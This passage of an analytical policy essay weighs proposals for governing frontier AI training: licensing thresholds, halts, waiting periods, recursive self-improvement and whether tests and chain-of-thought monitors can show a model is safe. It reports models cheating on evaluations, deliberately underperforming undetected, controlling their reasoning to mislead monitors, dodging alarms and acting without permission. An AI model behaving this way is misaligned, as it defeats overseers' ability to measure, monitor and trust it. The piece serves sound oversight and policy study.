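In January, before pretraining, the company submits a risk assessment. It forecasts that by the end of training the model will be able to break into well-defended networks without human help, which is one of the law's capability thresholds. The standard for that threshold requires the company to protect the model's weights against theft by a foreign intelligence service, and requires that outside experts have tried and failed to break out of the company's isolated training cluster. The company meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the experts got out. The authority could refuse permission, but it lets the run begin because the early checkpoints will be too weak to be dangerous. In return, the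 company must repair the cluster before the model reaches the threshold.

In April, a checkpoint reaches the threshold sooner than the company forecast, and the repairs are unfinished. The authority orders the company to stop training, and doesn't need evidence that the model has tried to escape to do so. Five weeks later, the experts try again to break out of the repaired cluster and fail, so training resumes.

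Training ends in July, and the company wants its engineers to use the model. That use needs a new assessment because the model would have access to the company's code and messages. A licensed tester finds that the model sometimes acts without its user's permission. No threshold covers this fault, so officials have to decide whether the risk is "unacceptable", a much vaguer test than a threshold. They allow the engineers to use the model on a restricted network, where embedded evaluators can check that the company keeps to the restriction. The company also has to wait 60 to 90 days before the model can help improve its successors.

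In October, the company applies to release the model. After another round of tests, the authority might permit a general release with the hacking abilities blocked. If the model later causes harm because the company was careless, the victims can still sue.

The company keeps its own power to stop at every stage, so this process would keep most of the speed that makes company control attractive in an emergency. The hardest decision in the example comes in July, when the law has no threshold for the fault that turned up. GPT-6.1 Astra had the same kind of fault, and OpenAI shelved the model even though no rule required it to.

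### No further scaling until safety is shown

Some people think the law should ban developers from training stronger models until there is good reason to believe they can do it safely.

The best-known version of this case is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI.

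The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, would go further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers cannot reliably choose the goals a model acquires through training. They expect a superintelligent system built this way to kill everyone. In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the compute limit in Anthropic's June framework. Outside estimates put the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twenty times MIRI's limit.

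Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to end the training of stronger models, Axios reported in November 2026. Their view deserves some weight because they may have seen unreleased models, and many presumably own shares that would lose value in a halt. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

Amodei's plan is vaguest about safety standards. The law he proposes needs one for each level of capability, but perhaps nobody knows what would make a much stronger model safe. A regulator that had to write a standard anyway would probably settle for one that companies could already meet. The argument for a halt is strongest here, because a ban doesn't need a standard until somebody wants to lift it.

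Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. This method works when each accident does limited damage and later aircraft can be improved. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct the mistake, so it would be a bad idea to wait for evidence of harm before setting the rules.

The Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, and some scientists might never agree, in which case the ban would be permanent. It also prohibits superintelligence, not the next training run. To justify stopping that run, its supporters have to add that nobody can tell in advance which run will produce superintelligence. This is plausible given how poorly anyone has predicted new abilities, but it was also true of every earlier run, and none of those produced superintelligence. MIRI's fixed compute limit avoids this problem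 but would ban many models that are probably harmless.

Amodei's proposed law would stop further scaling if a regulator set the capability threshold at today's frontier and required strong evidence of safety above it. Amodei and supporters of a halt mainly disagree about how much evidence a developer should need, and what should happen until the developer has it.

### Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt

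Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

The first reason is an argument against stopping alone. thezvi thinks that the United States has a larger lead than Amodei acknowledges and could manage the danger in other ways. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every relevant country joined. If so, Amodei's objection is to the difficulty of getting an agreement; otherwise, the other two reasons have to be strong enough without the first.

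The benefits of stronger models are a serious reason not to halt training for long. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying medical research would leave other families in the same position. But scientists could still use existing models during a halt, so it would delay only the additional benefits of stronger ones.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much this reason can support. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that stronger AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is generous. A one-year halt would then cost 6 million lives. If the danger is that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the halt saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the probability of that outcome by more than:

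6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or about 1 in 1,300

The benefits don't settle whether to halt, because the answer also depends on the size of the danger and how much an extra year of safety research would reduce it. Someone who thinks the year would reduce the danger by this much should favour the halt, even without counting future generations. Amodei's position makes more sense if the danger is far smaller or the year would be wasted.

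Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on his third reason, that companies can build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why Anthropic would notice if it were false. The second complaint is more damaging, because a promise to stop when the evidence turns bad is useful only if the company can recognise bad evidence, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations before the company tightened its controls. Amodei's plan partly answers the complaint, because the law he proposes would let a public authority stop Anthropic even if Anthropic still thought it was safe to continue.

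### Whether officials could judge a model

Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. For this reason he supported only disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024, when he thought detailed legislation might impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, but an agency would still need people who can assess those risks.

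The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a different plan, in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only for as many new frontier models as the center had the staff to evaluate in time.

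Amodei's plan gives the agency more power but doesn't remove the staffing problem. The agency would have few models to check, which helps. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government team could be faster than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The developer would also have to explain how to make its model safe, so officials would only need to look for flaws in the explanation. That is easier than working out the answer themselves, but it still takes considerable expertise.

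Officials might also be too cautious. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, because it feared the model would be used for fake news and spam. The model turned out to be fairly harmless. The Blaze concludes that people who predict catastrophe should have to provide evidence. That is fair, but the mistake did little harm, since OpenAI released the full model nine months after announcing it. The case for regulation in 2026 rests on actual break-ins as well as predictions.

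### Capture and abuse of power

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates. The FAA is an awkward example for Amodei here, because it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Although the FAA had failed as an inspector, it could still ground the 737 MAX, and it did so for 20 months, but only after the crashes and after many other countries had grounded it.

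Hot Air alleges that Anthropic would control the auditors through funding and personal ties. The article is partisan, but this worry does not depend on its wider claims. AI safety is a small field, and many of the people qualified to audit a frontier model have worked for AI companies, have taken money from them or have friends there.

Anthropic's June framework contains some sensible protections. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would disclose conflicts of interest. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common fund could pay them, and former employees might have to wait before auditing their old company. These measures would reduce any single company's influence, but not that of an industry acting together.

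Other critics fear that the authority would be too strong. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He objects, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government could use this power to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured.

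In June, Anthropic suggested that an agency might have to ask a court to impose each remedy. The agency might also be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. The limit to listed violations is hard to combine with the November plan. A fixed list would prevent the authority from responding to a danger that nobody listed, but the power to block any "unacceptable" risk would give it wide discretion. Precise capability thresholds would help because a court could check whether the authority had applied them evenly.

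### Whether the leading companies would gain

The Blaze and Le Pogam both repeat the complaint that regulation favours incumbents, who can afford to comply and would help write the rules.

The limits in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most newcomers. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $600 million on research would fall below both financial limits, even if it trained a model with well over 10²⁵ operations. This helps competition, but the model would be just as dangerous as one from a richer company. The November principles apply to developers at or near the frontier, which might close the gap but would bring some start-ups under the law.

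Capability thresholds would also constrain the company with the strongest model first, because it would reach each threshold before its rivals and might have to stop while they caught up. Incumbents would gain most if they helped to write standards that suited their own methods, so it matters a lot who takes part when the agency chooses those standards.

### Approval at the speed of AI development

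Critics can cite Amodei's June essay on how slow approval can be. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he wants regulators to speed this up because AI will soon produce many more drug candidates. A regulator that took even one year to approve a training run would often be judging plans the developer had already abandoned.

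Lawmakers could set a deadline, but they would also have to decide what happens when the authority misses it. If training could go ahead, an understaffed agency would approve runs by being slow, and if training had to wait, the agency would impose a halt that no legislature had voted for. The FDA lets a drug trial begin after 30 days unless it objects. A reasonable law might do the same for training runs below every capability threshold and make developers wait for a decision on runs above any of them.

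Delay also harms a company less when its rivals face the same delay. The leading American companies are so close together that one waiting alone for three months might lose its position. If all of them had to wait, their ranking would change much less.

Rules can go out of date faster than any single approval. About five months after Anthropic's June framework, Amodei asked for powers over training that it did not contain. If Congress had passed the framework immediately, the government would still have had no authority to stop the training runs that caused so much concern that autumn. A law that gave an agency broad powers and let it update the thresholds would last longer, but it would also give officials the discretion that Le Pogam fears.

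Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. To enact one, they would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the ground that China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The day after Amodei published his proposals, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

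## Whether company judgement can keep up when AI does the research

A company can judge a model well only if its staff have time to study it and understand how it was built. Both become harder as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The process is called "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems but had not reached full self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in September that full self-improvement was not happening yet and should wait until it was safe, Business Today reported.

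### Why reviewing a model gets harder

Reviewers have less time between models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so it probably finished two during METR's visit. METR wasn't trying to approve a particular model, but a safety review that took this long would often be out of date before reviewers wrote it up.

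Companies also get much of a model's value before any release review. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. But staff would find even a much smaller gain hard to give up. A review just before release also comes too late to affect what the model has already contributed to its successor.

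Reviewers increasingly use models to judge other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This makes sense, since people can't read everything that a large number of agents write. But if the company trained the reviewing model and the model under review in similar ways, they may share a fault that the review misses.

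Fewer people may understand the work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose sight of parts of its own development work, which people might then struggle to follow or control. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees and believed that nobody else at the company knew as much about measuring the acceleration. If those two left, the company would find it much harder to check its own estimates.

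The company also has a financial interest in the result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and that its prospectus warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that holds back a new model loses sales and research speed, because the model is both a product and a tool for building the next one.

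A public regulator would have just as little time and would probably also need AI to read the records, but it would not profit from approving the model.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Scientific American reported that each engineer now produces roughly eight times as much code in a typical quarter as a few years earlier. These figures measure the amount of code, not how useful it is.

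Research doesn't speed up in proportion to code output. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project goes at most twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One commenter on his post said that AI let them test more product ideas but that they found good ones about as often as before.

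Anthropic's index of AI-led research is closer to what a reviewer needs to know. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so the level could be wrong. The rise is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too.

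OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Human interns need help too, but a system that usually needs it on tasks of this length isn't yet close to running a research programme.

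### Whether the pace has doubled

AI could do a lot of the work without making progress much faster, for example if it mostly wrote code that nobody needed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the speed of progress directly, using AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress before then. METR had internal benchmark scores, including some for unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

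The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution:

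1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 1.18

This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's explanations for the lower figure were that Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, whereas much of research is deciding which question to ask.

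METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

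Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, had been the best evidence against a doubling. The company put the acceleration in its pace at 1.5 times or more but found no sustained doubling, a conclusion that held for about six weeks.

| When (2026) | Who | Assessment of Anthropic's pace | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August** | Anthropic, in its risk report | Acceleration of less than 2 times | Zinner |
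| **September** | Anthropic, on Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling | thezvi |
| **Before METR's report** | Anthropic, on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| **5 November** | METR | 1.9 times, including unreleased models | METR |
| **9 November** | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.2 | This model had probably not met the company's threshold | Zinner |
| **10 November** | Anthropic, in a filing to investors | Threshold for a doubling met, based on expected progress | Zinner |

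Outsiders had little chance of seeing this for themselves, because the evidence that Anthropic sped up beyond a single jump comes from unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

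### Forecasts for the next two years

Pachocki worries most about AI doing research on pretraining. For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics. When it upgraded to a better pretrained model, the models suddenly began solving one problem after another. Pachocki argues that the same could happen in deep learning, where researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

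Pachocki partly concedes a weakness in the comparison. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but a researcher with a new pretraining method has to run experiments, and the most convincing ones are large and expensive. Many new ideas might therefore leave OpenAI with a long queue for its computers. Pachocki also attributes most of the steep improvement in OpenAI's 2026 models to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation. But according to OpenAI, he says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

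He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to make it safe to speed up pretraining as much as AI would allow. If he is right, automated research would increase the capabilities of a company's models faster than the company's ability to judge their safety.

Pachocki also co-wrote a paper, published on 28 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. Its signatories include senior people at the two leading companies and prominent critics of the industry. The paper cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. The writer Benjamin Todd made a more aggressive forecast. He extended Anthropic's data on automation and concluded that Claude would lead the company's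 research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Todd's forecast rests on a few months of data and assumes that the last part of the work is no harder to automate than the first. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was helping them mainly as an assistant, and nobody has shown that a company can maintain its pace of research without human researchers.

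### Thresholds for AI self-improvement

OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for this risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that speed for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation.

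There are also two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is not close to doing. The second is for the company to make two years' normal progress in one. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as compute.

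OpenAI's fivefold test would be met very late. If "several months" means six and the pace jumps straight from its 2024 level to five times that, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the test. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, also gives little warning, because a model that meets it already has the ability the threshold is supposed to guard against. OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement precisely, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the company had reached the fivefold pace.

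Anthropic's twofold test is earlier and clearer, and it applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. Expectations matter because benchmark scores improve only after the research that produced them. Anthropic relied on expectations on 10 November, when it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This was more cautious than waiting for proof, but Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

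The companies also certify themselves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Anthropic has done better by inviting METR to review its reasoning, and the results show that this review was needed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

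METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not quite crossed the threshold.

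The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so no measurement could have shown whether a doubling had occurred. The conclusion depended on who had the burden of proof. If a company has to act once it can no longer rule out a doubling, Anthropic probably should have acted in the summer.

The most telling evidence about company judgement comes from Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. The second statement is stronger evidence than the first because it reports a past event, whereas companies have legal reasons to warn investors of every conceivable risk. One of the best-informed developers, with staff assigned to measuring acceleration, had at least once noticed it only after it had happened.

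OpenAI's threshold is reached later than Anthropic's but requires a stronger response. At its Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for threats from both employees and AI systems. Anthropic also plans security research, systematic alignment tests and further risk reports. None of these measures requires it to stop training. Anthropic did decide to delay pretraining its next model, but it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before it announced that it had met the threshold.

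One proposed alternative is to halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. Evaluators can test a model against this limit directly, without having to work out why a company has sped up.

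Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in spring 2026, so a model would need about 4.4 more doublings to reach the limit. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would take about 18 months and bring the halt in the autumn of 2027. But METR (2026) warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Somebody would have to devise tasks that take people weeks, and pay people to do them, before anyone could enforce the limit. Two months is also arbitrary, though a limit that evaluators could measure would still be better than OpenAI's undefined "generation".

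### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News. The delay would give human researchers time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic's own trial uses a 14-day wait, which starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

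If capability doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it normally grows by a factor of 2^(d/122) over a wait of d days.

| Waiting period | Normal growth over that time |
|---|---|
| **14 days** (Anthropic's trial) | 1.08 times |
| **60 days** (lower end of Amodei's proposal) | 1.4 times |
| **90 days** (upper end) | 1.7 times |

These factors are a rough guide to how far the models doing the research would lag behind the company's best model, not to how much progress a wait prevents. Research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. But the wait applies to every new frontier model, so small delays can add up. The calculation also assumes smooth growth at a fixed rate, although models arrive in steps and the rate depends on how good the research models are. The four-month figure describes the length of tasks that models can complete, which may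 be a poor measure of how much they contribute to research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, took some of this into account using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait gained about 2.1 days per day of waiting, and at that rate even one extra year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, since the 14-day wait gained about 2.6 days per day and the return seems to fall as the wait grows. The model is speculative, but given these results the proposal seems unlikely to provide the extra time Amodei wants.

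Other critics reach the same view more directly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near a cliff, and thinks the driver should stop the car rather than slow down a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

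A wait can still be useful even if it adds little time overall. A model that works against its developers could do lasting damage by tampering with its successor's training, and two weeks of tests might reveal the problem first. But the wait helps only if reviewers can learn enough in that time. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is discouraging, because staff discovered some of the model's faults only by using it for real work.

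The exemption for safety research makes this harder. During the 14 days, Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. There is a good case for this. Defenders benefit from having the best model, and Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues after delaying its next pretraining run and moving staff to this work. But safety and security work may bring a model close to the monitors and barriers meant to contain it, and the company would be trusting the model with that work before the 14 days of study ended.

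The exemption is also hard to define. Making a model follow instructions more reliably improves its alignment and probably also makes it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides whether such work is exempt. The company could also affect when the wait begins, because the wait starts when training ends and a developer can often choose whether to call a model finished or train it a bit more.

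Anthropic's commitment, as worded, sets a waiting period but no test that the model must pass by the end of it. If the researchers are still unsure about the model on day 14, the company may use it to work on the next model anyway. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency extend the wait in that situation, but the agency would need a way to tell that the model was not yet safe to use.

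## Whether tests can show that a model is safe to train further

Company reviews, industry limits and government licences all rely on somebody testing a model and interpreting the results correctly. A test can support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that the safeguards around it work, or that it will behave well when nobody is testing it. Current tests are fairly good at showing that a weak model lacks an ability, but poor at showing how a strong model behaves outside tests. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because developers can rely less on a model being too weak to do harm and have to rely more on it behaving well.

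### Whether a model lacks a dangerous ability

METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, could automate AI research or keep itself running outside its developer's control. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. The estimate was imprecise but still supported that conclusion, because a model that can manage at most about six hours of work is a long way from replacing a research team.

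In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got a much less useful answer. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. It cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts an attempt in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
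|---|---|---|
| **As a failure** (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Not at all** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As a success** | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Ignoring the attempt left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

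If a regulator had banned further training of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol's central estimate would have been under the limit by METR's usual scoring rule and over it by the other two. The choice of rule would have determined whether OpenAI could continue. A regulator setting such a threshold therefore has to specify, before anyone sees the results, how to count cheating. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the regulator would have to specify that wording too.

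METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This reasoning was sensible, but it relied on expert judgement and on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

Low scores also prove little unless the model was trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, even by monitors built to look for this. The result doesn't show that Astra would do this unprompted, but it means that a developer who cites a low score as evidence of safety also needs evidence that the model did its best.

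### Whether the safeguards work

How strong a safeguard looks depends on how hard testers attack it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside material, such as a web page. Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran a different set of attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario. It estimated that 8.5% of them would eventually succeed, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra's result is a clear improvement on Sol's, but a model with months of training time could make far more than 15 attempts to get past a barrier. Anthropic raised a related concern about misuse in a paper of 13 November, arguing that tests with a single prompt may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

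Monitoring is the most important safeguard against the dangers of training itself, and much of it relies on reading the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this promising but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour and might not last. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor.

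To measure this, OpenAI had Astra do a task and then asked a second model, the monitor, what Astra had done, for example whether a hint had changed its answer. OpenAI then compared the monitor's verdict with the truth. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. When it saw only the model's actions, it did better with Astra than with Sol. When it saw everything, Astra was still generally harder to read than Sol.

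OpenAI also tested how well models can control their own chain of thought. It gave them ordinary problems with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. A high score is worrying because a model that can control its reasoning could also use it to mislead a monitor. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a desk and a mug before giving the right answer.

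Some results are reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that requires such reasoning should still leave traces. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of its systems, a monitor that saw the full record and was tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing. But that monitor was free to raise many false alarms. OpenAI's everyday system has to decide which alarms are urgent enough to wake the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alarm.

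Astra can also do a growing range of tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest that the length of such tasks may have increased about tenfold.

More information does not always help a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which AISI used a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The model's plausible explanations may have made its actions look innocent, but nobody has established the cause. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of cases. In other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

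In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Sources at the leading companies had told Axios that some unreleased models showed signs of concealing their reasoning, according to Business Standard. Because the sources were anonymous, their claim deserves less weight than AISI's tests, but it also suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor.

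Some of this decline may result from design choices. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a model's calculations through the same layers several times. This could let the model do more of its thinking without writing anything down. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

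OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The Astra card does not specify the limit.

### Whether a model behaves well outside the test

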